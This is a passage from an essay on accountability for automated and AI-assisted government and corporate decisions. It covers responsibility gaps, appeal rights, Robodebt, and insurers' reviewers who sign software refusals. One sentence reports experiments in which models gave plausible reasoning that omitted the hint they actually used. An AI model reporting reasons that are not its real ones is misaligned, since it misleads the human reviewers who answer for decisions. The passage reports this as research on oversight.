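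### What retraining or withdrawing a model achieves

Masley believes reprogramming can replace sanctions, but that depends on what sanctions are for. They may deter wrongdoing, give wrongdoers what they deserve, remove unfit people from office, compensate victims, or express public censure.

Masley is largely right about deterrence. Officials who fear dismissal take more care, but engineers can change a model's behavior by retraining it, without relying on fear. If the retraining works, it corrects every copy of the model at once, whereas disciplining an official may improve only that official's work. Retraining doesn't warn other models the way a dismissal warns colleagues, but withdrawing a model costs its developer money and may make other developers more careful.

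Vallor and Vierkant argue that reliable behavior is not enough for responsibility, because they think blame should also help people understand why their conduct was wrong. Someone waiting for an unemployment payment might reasonably care more about reliability.

Withdrawing a system also removes a bad decision-maker from office completely. But while an agency can dismiss one careless referee and carry on, withdrawing a system that drafts every ruling might halt the whole office's work. The agency then has a strong reason to keep a faulty system running.

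Retraining or withdrawing a model doesn't compensate anyone. The model owns nothing, so any money has to come from the company or agency behind it. This is a poor argument for human decision-makers, because the agency usually pays for its officials' mistakes too. Giving machines their own legal liability could make matters worse. In a 2019 review for Jotwell, Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two coauthors that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields".

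The machine falls furthest short on desert. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold someone morally responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse and deserving punishment. We distinguish remorse from annoyance at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice. We couldn't do this with a machine that looks like a filing cabinet, and nothing it did would establish that it was really suffering.

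Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that it is controversial to tie moral agency to having a certain kind of body. A critic might also reply that engineers could build a robot with an expressive face. Pasquale answers that such a robot would only simulate remorse. That is plausible for existing machines, but it assumes that the robot feels nothing. Sparrow and Flenady's larger argument requires only the more widely held view that machines are not moral agents, whatever the reason. If that view is right, retraining a model after a wrong may prevent another, but it doesn't punish anyone.

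How much desert matters depends on the case. Taylor could reasonably want an official punished for refusing her out of spite, but if the official misread a file, she mainly needs the decision reversed. Desert matters little for honest mistakes like this, which are the kind an accurate AI system is supposed to remedy.

Public censure doesn't depend entirely on having a human decision-maker. A court can declare a refusal unlawful whether software or an official produced it, and Taylor still learns from the declaration that she was wronged. But software won't feel ashamed, and an experiment by Schillemans and Aleksovska suggests why this could matter even where a forum has no power to punish. They studied the decisions of administrative leaders in Denmark under different conditions of nonpunitive accountability, and found that a combination of extrinsic and relational motivation explained those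 decisions. People respond to such a forum partly because of their relationship with it. The head of an agency can have that relationship with an ombudsman whether or not officials make the agency's decisions.

### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Punishment and censure both need a suitable target, and the argument for a responsibility gap is that sometimes there is none. *Instrumental Robots* illustrates this argument with an autonomous weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. The weapon is not a moral agent, so it can't be to blame. If its designers and operators could neither foresee nor prevent the act, it seems unfair to blame them. Yet it seems that somebody must be responsible for an act this serious.

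Andreas Matthias introduced the argument in 2004 for machines that learn. Their designers cannot predict each action even when the machine is working properly, and Vallor and Vierkant explain that we may have to accept this unpredictability to get better performance overall. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. In 2016 John Danaher added the retribution gap, which arises because people who suffer harm want to punish someone, but a robot is not a suitable target and the humans behind it may not deserve punishment. The danger is that people will punish a scapegoat.

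Both arguments are mainly about blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a distinction between gaps in culpability and gaps in accountability. A forum can often demand an account without finding anyone guilty. A court could make the housing agency explain Taylor's refusal, reverse it and change its procedures even if nobody at the agency had behaved badly. The responsibility gap is therefore a stronger argument for human soldiers than for human benefits officers.

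Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson argue that whoever deployed the machine is responsible because they knew it was unpredictable and could have left it unused. This argument works for a reckless deployment, but it is weaker if the machine makes fewer errors than people would, since deploying it was then arguably the right choice, and leaving it unused would have harmed more people.

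Daniel Tigard points out that we already hold people to account when their dogs bite, and can likewise demand that the people behind a machine do better in future. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap reduces either to the familiar problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. That may show that AI has created no new philosophical problem, but a victim harmed by many people's small contributions still has nobody in particular to confront.

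Another approach is for someone to accept responsibility voluntarily, which Maximilian Kiener argues people can do even when they are not to blame. Danaher calls it "responsibilisation" when someone accepts responsibility for a tragic choice, one in which every option involves some moral loss. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to choices people must make under unavoidable uncertainty, such as a radiologist's choice to defer to an AI system.

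Someone who volunteers to take responsibility gives the victim a person to approach, and may sincerely try to put things right. But Vallor and Vierkant object that this proposal doesn't explain why it matters who takes responsibility. A hospital's press officer could volunteer to answer for every wrong diagnosis, and few patients would be satisfied. Institutions might also press junior staff to volunteer, and blame them for errors they couldn't have prevented.

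### Vulnerability rather than control

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has focused on the wrong conditions. Matthias assumes that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing and controlling it. People often fail these conditions too, yet still hold each other responsible. Vallor and Vierkant support this partly with experiments in which subliminal cues, such as a national flag, changed people's choices. They concede that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but the stocking and choice-blindness experiments also suggest that people know their own reasons poorly.

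Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, Vallor and Vierkant argue that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them better at acting responsibly. On this view, responsible agency is a skill that needs practice, like mountain biking, more than a stable condition, like lactose intolerance. Other people's resentment and gratitude provide the feedback. Because this feedback works only on someone it can affect, Vallor and Vierkant describe the problem as a vulnerability gap rather than a responsibility gap, in which an injured person is exposed to the system's power but nobody in the system is exposed to that person's reaction.

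Their main example is a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one version, a clinician made the diagnosis and can't explain why, even in hindsight. The patient still knows whom to confront, and the clinician has a reputation, a career and a conscience at stake. The patient's distress may make the clinician humbler and readier to consult a colleague next time. In another version, an AI system made the diagnosis, and a medical professional on a large team only checks samples of its results. The patient doesn't know whether to approach this professional, a data scientist or the engineer who built the model, and none of them has reason to think the duty is theirs.

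Vallor and Vierkant add a variation in which the medical professional invented and built the system and deployed it alone. This person may be just as unable to explain the diagnosis, but plainly must answer to the patient. The variation supports their claim that the involvement of many people matters more than a lack of knowledge or control. It also weakens the case for human decision-makers, because a machine made the diagnosis and the patient still has a responsible person to face. An institution might try to reproduce this by naming an official to answer to each person its software judges.

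Naming an official would achieve little by itself. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. The agent did not cause the problem, knows no more about it than the passenger does, and can only point to an automated app. The agent is still vulnerable to the passenger's anger, but the anger is unfair and the agent learns nothing useful from it. The named official at the housing agency would need some influence over Taylor's case or the software for Taylor's reaction to improve anything.

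This failure is older than AI, as Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge, since large organizations have long divided decisions among people who never meet those affected. Their comparison therefore favors human decision-makers most where a clinician sees the patient or a referee holds the hearing, and much less where an official decides from a file in another city.

### Judges who could be judged

Another account of exposure concerns the law that a judge applies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the source of Pasquale's principle of role-reversibility, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as the technology improves. They therefore defend human judgment by arguing that judges should be open to judgment themselves.

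Pasquale explains in his review that a judge should be able to see the law as constraints that citizens have imposed on themselves, even though someone else happens to face them today. The defendant should be able to see the trial as something citizens carry out themselves, even though someone else happens to be the judge. The jury is the model because its members judge as ordinary people who could have been on trial themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept the odd consequence that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

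Role-reversibility fits juries better than most of the decisions that governments now automate. The official who refused Taylor may be subject to the same housing law, but may own a house and have no realistic prospect of applying for assistance. The reversal of roles is rather theoretical if legal eligibility is enough, but if officials must have a real chance of needing the benefit, many of them would not meet that requirement.

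Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more generally that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Democratic government could therefore require it of human judges but not of AI judges. For example, human judges who were exempt from the law might favor harsh penalties that they would never suffer, so subjecting judges to the law restrains them. An AI judge would not benefit from such an exemption, and its designers could test directly for undue harshness.

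This reply succeeds only if role-reversibility is valuable for what it produces. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) also argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. A model can recommend a lighter sentence, so their claim has to be that leniency is mercy only when it comes from someone who could have stood in the defendant's place. That ideal is recognizable in criminal justice but has less force in a benefits office, where leniency helps a claimant pay the rent whether it comes from a person or a model.

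Someone who rejects role-reversibility can still oppose AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes them on a different ground in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), arguing that their outputs lack the rationales that valid legal decisions need.

### How expecting to answer affects human judgment

Vallor and Vierkant's clinician becomes more careful after facing an injured patient. Psychologists have studied for decades whether accountability generally has this effect. In one of Philip Tetlock's early experiments, people who expected to justify their judgment of a legal case remembered more of the evidence and did not give undue weight to what they had read first. But by 1999 the overall evidence was mixed, and *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect, and when it makes bias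 worse.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and called the one that does "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Before they make up their minds, people must learn that they will have to answer for their decision to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They then look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, since they can't tell which objections are coming. If they know the audience's opinion, the easiest course is to adopt it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

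Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list benefits of accountability, including better-calibrated probability estimates and closer attention to evidence against one's own hypothesis. The harms include defensiveness, continued investment in failing projects, and excessive risk aversion. For instance, an official who gets into trouble only for overpaying claimants has good reason to refuse every doubtful claim, and those refusals may be wrong even if they are easy to defend.

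It also matters whether people answer for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Judging people by their procedures avoids this problem, but the procedures can become a ritual in which people spend their effort on looking rigorous.

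Later research is more encouraging overall. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behavior. But 83 percent of the experiments took place in laboratories and 73 percent used student samples, which leaves doubts about how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

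Two experiments with professionals found different effects of accountability. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer, recalled the information more accurately and were not swayed by what they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate. Many officials, like the advertising staff, have constituencies to please.

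Where accountability makes officials more accurate, defenders of human decision-makers should not count the gain twice. Officials whose decisions can be appealed already expect that they may have to justify them. If they get ten cases in a hundred wrong, that error rate includes any improvement the expectation has brought.

Accountability can also pressure decision-makers to accept AI advice they should reject. Nevada plans an investigation whenever a referee revises the AI's draft, so referees know before deciding a case that signing the draft unchanged will avoid questions. Tetlock's work suggests that this encourages conformity. The agency could reduce the pressure by also questioning referees about a random sample of the drafts they signed unchanged.

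## Appealing a decision to a person

Reasons, answers and an apology would still leave Taylor without a home unless somebody reversed the refusal. An appeal that can do this has several steps, and a failure at one can make the others worthless. The agency tells her about the decision, and she finds grounds for disputing it. She sees the evidence against her and gives her side at a hearing. A reviewer with the power to change the result does so, and the agency provides the home or the money she should have had. If the software was at fault, somebody also fixes it so that the next applicant doesn't have to appeal.

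The legal scholar Danielle Citron worked out the best-known American design for such appeals in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which examined computer programs that had taken over decisions about health coverage, food stamps and air travel. These programs were far simpler than current AI, but they already made appeals hard to win. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, including those of private companies. American proposals had relied mainly on checking whole systems, which may reduce errors but gives no remedy to a person who has already suffered one.

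### Notice

Nobody can appeal a decision they don't know about. Citron found that benefit systems in California and Texas had cut people off without warning, and that some parents never heard about child-support debts a computer had wrongly assigned to them. In other cases people receive a notice, but it contains too little information for them to answer it.

The programmers of Colorado's benefits software changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her benefits, but the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or the programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The result might even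 depend on whether the caseworker recorded her as a "beggar", a question the software included although no federal or state policy required it. If the notice says only that she doesn't qualify, she can't tell which of these to dispute.

Citron would make the software record the facts and rules behind each step, so that the agency could include them in the notice. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) adds that a notice should tell people what they would have to show to win an appeal. It recommends the same protection when software only advises an official. Suppose a loan officer may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580, and the software gives someone 580. The officer formally makes the decision, but the applicant has no chance of changing it without knowing about the score.

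Clear notices would not remove every obstacle to an appeal. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes often can't pay a lawyer, and that an appeal may require time away from work or from caring for someone. The same right to appeal could therefore be much more useful to the people who need the benefit least.

### Why an explanation may not show that a decision was wrong

After receiving a notice, a person needs grounds for an appeal. Computer scientists often propose counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to someone's data that would have changed the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. The European court that ruled on CK's phone contract suggested this kind of information. But *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that such explanations don't show whether the decision was wrong.

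A model trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the applicant might conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

Suppose, though, that the bank approves people whose probability of repaying is above 50 percent, and that this applicant's true probability is 45 percent for either amount. The model estimates 40 percent for the smaller loan and 60 percent for the larger one. By the bank's standard, refusing the smaller loan was correct, and approving the larger one would have been a mistake. If the true probability were 55 percent, the refusal would be the mistake. The applicant would get the same explanation in both cases.

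Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common methods. LIME estimates which features raise or lower the score for people similar to the applicant. Anchors looks for a few features that almost guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. If either method's output conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the model must be wrong about somebody similar to the applicant, though it may still be right about the applicant.

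The loan example is extreme. The researchers chose the rejected applicant who needed the smallest change, and their model was right only 68 percent of the time. Since 70 percent of the applicants were good risks, approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A more accurate model would produce fewer such odd results, but each would be just as ambiguous.

Evidence of a mistake in the file, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name, can count against the decision itself. If the model approves the applicant once the mistake is corrected, the agency can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Taylor needed this kind of evidence. To find it, people have to see their files, and Freiesleben and colleagues would also let them run the model with corrected data.

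An appeal may also bring in relevant evidence that the model didn't use. If software flags a student's exam for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. The flag could be reasonable given the exam answers alone but wrong given all the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of errors, but the proof assumes that the decision-maker weighs the evidence perfectly. A human reviewer who gives too much weight to a moving letter could do worse than a model that didn't have the letter.

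Another reason for doubt is that developers make some arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 65 would refuse an applicant and 35 would approve her. The 65 are wrong if she should be approved, and the 35 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model chosen at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about her.

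Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the evidence that can justify reversing a decision. It seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it, since most of the models would still refuse the applicant. Their bound can also understate the strength of an appeal. If 95 of the 100 models would approve the applicant and the bank happened to use one of the other five, the bound falls to 5 percent, although she has more reason to complain than before.

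In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard for explanations. They hold that contestability needs only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn a decision. By this standard, the loan applicant's odd result might justify a second look. Some counterfactuals are much stronger evidence. A job applicant who learned that they would have got an interview if they were white, with everything else the same, would have grounds for complaint however accurate the model was overall.

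But a company can choose which counterfactual to disclose, and it has little reason to choose an embarrassing one. Checking for discrimination also takes a lot of work, because a model might favor white men without favoring white people or men in general. With ten protected characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to vary. Many errors call for a simpler check. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. The bank could find the mistake by showing her the figure.

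Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a caseworker's help. Without a limit, someone might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People often don't know which facts about their lives might matter legally, but the caseworker would. This is a good argument for a human adviser, but it doesn't show that a human should make the decision.

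These tests mostly look for errors by the decision-maker's own standards, so they wouldn't help Taylor to challenge the agency's rule itself.

### The hearing and the reviewer

American courts decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case. They weigh the person's interest, the errors that more procedure would probably prevent, and the cost to the government. Citron argues that this test undervalues challenges to software. An expert may have to study the code to show that a program misapplies the law, and a court would probably think this too expensive for one food-stamp claim.

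If an expert costs $40,000 and a claim is worth $2,000, the claim alone doesn't justify the expense. But if the same software fault has cost 5,000 people $2,000 each, finding it is worth $10 million. In *Goss v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court declined to give suspended pupils a full trial-style hearing, partly because schools would have had to pay for one in every later suspension. With software, programmers can correct a rule once and apply it to every later case at almost no cost. Citron therefore wants courts to count the benefit to everyone who will be subject to the program's decisions.

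A hearing achieves little if the reviewer assumes that the computer is right. Courts may disqualify a hearing officer for a financial stake in a case or a personal connection with someone in it, but they don't disqualify one for trusting software too much. Citron proposes training hearing officers to expect errors and requiring them to explain in writing which of the computer's findings they relied on and why.

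The reviewer must also be able to go beyond the software's criteria. Landau and colleagues give the example of a law that entitles people to medically necessary treatment. A program might check only a few signs of necessity, but a patient should be able to present any other evidence that bears on the legal question. Otherwise the programmers have in effect rewritten the law. A human reviewer has a clear advantage over software that accepts only a fixed list of inputs, but the advantage is smaller over a language model that can read a doctor's letter.

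Even a capable reviewer can lack independence. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a company shouldn't control which cases its reviewers may hear or what records they may see. Reviewers should also have short, published deadlines, and a missed deadline shouldn't count as a refusal. These conditions matter because an organization can gain credibility by offering appeals even if its reviewers have no real power.

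### Four ways to design a right to contest

Article 22 of the GDPR includes rights to contest an automated decision, to obtain human intervention and to express a point of view. It gives little detail on how these rights should work, and Kaminski and Urban call the right to contest "barely articulated". They compare it with three other schemes. Laws of this kind differ in whether they set precise rules or a general standard, and in whether they mainly provide a procedure or also establish what counts as a valid complaint.

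People can sometimes reverse a decision without any reviewer, human or AI. Under American copyright law, a copyright owner can notify a website that a user has posted infringing material, and the site takes it down to avoid liability. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the site restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Nobody has to judge who is right unless the dispute reaches court. However, an unfounded complaint can suppress lawful material for a while.

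The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit-card charges, defines billing errors and gives cardholders 60 days to report one in writing. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. The cardholder needn't pay the disputed amount in the meantime, so the company loses more from a delay than the customer does.

Under Europe's "right to be forgotten," someone can ask a search engine to remove results about them, and the company has to weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information. The law sets this substantive standard but leaves much of the procedure to the company. The GDPR's right to contest is vaguer still, specifying neither a detailed procedure nor what a person must show to win.

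The credit-card scheme seems the best model for routine benefits decisions. A claimant who needs money for rent would gain more from a deadline and continued payments than from a general right to express a view. But a charge that the cardholder never made is easier to identify than a mistaken judgment about disability. Precise rules can guarantee a prompt review of such a judgment, but the reviewer will still need a broader standard to decide the case.

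### What Medicare Advantage appeals can and can't show

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, mainly to Americans aged 65 or over, and often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health-policy research organization, insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

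These figures cover refusals by people as well as those involving software, so they don't measure the accuracy of AI. They do show that people may not appeal even when an appeal is very likely to succeed. The first appeal goes back to the insurer that refused the request, so most of the successful appeals required only that the insurer look again. If the insurer upholds its refusal, an independent reviewer considers the case.

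The refusals that people appeal are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that four in five refusals were wrong. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal when the patient has a strong case. Appeals may also include records missing from the original request, in which case the insurer might have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. An insurer may also give in because continuing the dispute would cost more than the treatment.

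The successful appeals amounted to about 9 percent of all refusals. The error rate among refusals could therefore be anywhere from about 9 percent, if those were the only wrong ones, to 98 percent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures alone can't rule either out.

To narrow the range, someone also has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. In 13 percent of the refused requests for advance approval, the treatment met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is older than the KFF figures, but it shows how far the error rate for all refusals can fall below the overturn rate for appeals.

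Landau and colleagues advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a faulty system. That is sensible, but a low rate doesn't show that the system works well. People may accept an insurer's wrong refusal because they are too ill to fight it, don't understand the notice, or assume the insurer must be right.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that appeals can work for individuals without correcting the system. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a simple calculation, not AI, to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but the benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

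For example, someone might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits in the second half. The calculation would give them an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The government could then demand back benefits they had been fully entitled to. It expected people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

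Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. His reasoning applied to a vast number of other cases. The government didn't challenge the ruling at the tribunal's higher level, where it would have risked a published decision against the scheme. It accepted the result for the person who had appealed and kept sending similar demands to others.

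The courts took longer to stop the scheme because the government could settle disputes one at a time. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero. Deanna Amato continued her case after getting a refund, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

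The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticized how the government had handled the tribunal's decisions. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so one person's win did little to warn others or help their lawyers. The commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that raised significant legal or policy questions.

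Robodebt gives some support to the case for human review. Carney questioned the legal basis of the calculation, whereas a reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have upheld the debts. But an independent reviewer who got the law right was not enough, because the tribunal could cancel only the debt in front of it and could not make the government stop using the calculation.

This is the opposite of what Citron hoped for. Because a single rule produced so many of the debts, one successful appeal could have led to a correction for everyone. Instead, the government lost little from individual appeals and kept the money from people who never appealed. A stronger system would require an agency that loses on a general point to suspend similar decisions until it changes the rule or wins a further appeal. It would also require the agency to reopen earlier cases, since correcting the software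 doesn't repay anyone.

Citron describes a related problem in how agencies learn from mistakes. Officials will probably study the software if a terrorist gets through a computerized check and boards a plane, but probably not if the check stops a four-year-old. Correcting only one kind of error can make a system worse for the people who suffer the other kind. Appeals usually have the opposite bias. People who receive money by mistake rarely appeal, so an agency that learned only from appeals would become too generous. Agencies therefore also need to check a sample of approvals.

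### Feeling fairly treated

People may value a human hearing even if it doesn't change the result. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people assessed the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. On average, they thought the human proceedings were fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people considered the AI proceedings at least as fair.

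The preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and careful consideration than from doubts that an AI judge would let people speak. This weakens the case for treating that preference as a reason, separate from accuracy, to accept a less accurate human decision-maker. If people prefer human judges because they expect them to be more accurate, the preference might fade as they learn that an AI system makes fewer mistakes.

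In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between processes for reviewing algorithmic decisions. The processes differed in who conducted the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. When the researchers asked what made a process fair, the answers included being properly understood and being treated with dignity, but also having the best chance of a favorable outcome. Some of the support for human review may therefore come from a hope that a person will be more lenient.

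Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied human oversight and the right to appeal separately in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. A study of this size could miss a small effect, but the result suggests that people may care more about being able to challenge a decision than about human oversight.

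All these participants judged imaginary cases. Someone who has actually lost a benefit might care much more about speaking to a person, or might care only about getting the money back. The experiments also measured perceptions, so they can't show which procedure corrects more errors.

A polite hearing can leave people satisfied with a wrong decision. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept even unfavorable decisions when an authority listens, seems neutral and explains itself. This helps when the decision is correct, because the losing party can see that somebody took the case seriously. When the decision is wrong, the same treatment may discourage people from appealing further. Conversely, a Medicare patient might win an appeal by sending the insurer one missing record, without speaking to anyone, and still feel badly treated.

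An agency that wants to know whether its appeals work has to measure both how people are treated during the review and whether the review corrects errors. For the first, it can ask the people who appealed, both winners and losers. For the second, it needs independent experts to decide a random sample of cases again, including some that nobody appealed, without seeing the original result.

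## What a human reviewer needs in order to answer for a decision

Suppose a housing official reviews Taylor's appeal and upholds the refusal. If the official worked through her case, they can tell her what persuaded them and what evidence would have changed their mind, but if they just signed what the software recommended, they can only repeat the recommendation. The agency can name the official as the decision-maker in both cases, but the name is of little use to Taylor if the official didn't make the decision themselves.

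### What makes a decision the reviewer's own

Taylor might ask whether the official could have decided otherwise. A real review requires that the official have the authority to do so. If agency policy were to refuse everyone with a flag, the official could decide only whether there is a flag. Reviewers can also have formal authority that they can't freely use. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted. The company described the algorithm as a guide, but former employees said that missing the target put their jobs at risk.

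Taylor might also ask whether the official read her file. An official who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to check an income against a limit, but not to work out whether two criminal records belong to the same person.

If Taylor asks how the official knows the conviction is hers, the official needs evidence that didn't come from the software. A court record with a date of birth or a photograph might settle the matter, but the software's flag alone can't. A screen full of details about Taylor can look like independent evidence even when the software selected all of them.

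Finally, she might ask why the official trusted the background check. To answer, the official has to know the check's limits, for instance that it matches people by name and so confuses people who share one. Training should include cases the software got wrong, because an official who rarely sees a mistake may not recognize one.

Meeting only some of these conditions may achieve very little. An official with full authority but no evidence can only guess, and complete court records don't help someone who has only two minutes to read them.

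### Following a recommendation without knowing its reasons

A reviewer who agrees with the software may also need to know why it made its recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. A hiring system ranks April last, perhaps because of her race. If the system rejects her automatically, that may leave a responsibility gap.

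Baum and colleagues therefore want Herbert to make the final decision. He will probably take more care if others can blame him for it, and April will be able to demand an apology and amends from him.

But leaving the decision to Herbert is not enough. On a common philosophical view, people are directly responsible for an act only if they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. If someone flips a light switch and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbor, that person is not directly responsible for the harm. Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but if he can't find out why the system ranked her last, he may not know he is discriminating against her. He would then be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, which is what April most wants somebody to answer for.

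Reasons also matter when Herbert has doubts. Baum and colleagues point out that a recommendation can be the best one given the system's data and still be terrible given something that only the reviewer knows. Suppose the system favors a candidate for her long experience with one supplier, and Herbert knows that the company is about to drop that supplier. If he sees only the ranking, he can't tell that what he knows weakens the case for her.

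A critic could reply that Herbert is to blame for relying on a system he didn't understand, or that such reliance is often reasonable. Doctors act on laboratory results without knowing the chemistry, and Sparrow and Flenady would let people vouch for a machine based on its record. Both points seem right, but they shift what Herbert answers for to his general trust in the system. He can defend that trust, but he still can't tell April why she came last.

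The system's stated reasons may not help Herbert, because they may not be what produced its ranking. In Anthropic's experiments, models often gave plausible reasoning that left out the hint they had used to reach their answer. If the hiring system's explanation is that April lacks leadership experience, when her race decided the ranking, Herbert may be worse off than if he had no explanation, because he now has a respectable reason to follow the ranking. He needs to read April's application himself. If he then rejects her on the merits of her application, he can answer for the decision with his own reasons, even if the system's were different. He needs the system's actual reasons only if he means to defer to it.

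Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where the stakes are low or there is no time for a person to take over, as in some emergencies with driverless cars. Decisions about jobs, loans and benefits rarely fall into either group.

### Reviewers who only sign

In 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were refusing claims in batches. A program picked out claims for treatments that weren't on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

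Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool that sped up payments, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. Many of the refusals may also have been correct. But according to ProPublica, the doctors signed them without opening the patients' files. Although the doctors had medical training and the authority to approve a claim, a patient who asked them for reasons would have learned nothing beyond what was in the program's list.

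Courts have begun to examine what review took place behind such signatures. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not let the drivers give their side to these employees in person, and had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

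Uber had to show that the review was real. This mattered because a driver who gets a standard message about fraud cannot tell whether anyone spent an hour or a second on the case, but the company can find out.

### Reviewers who take the blame

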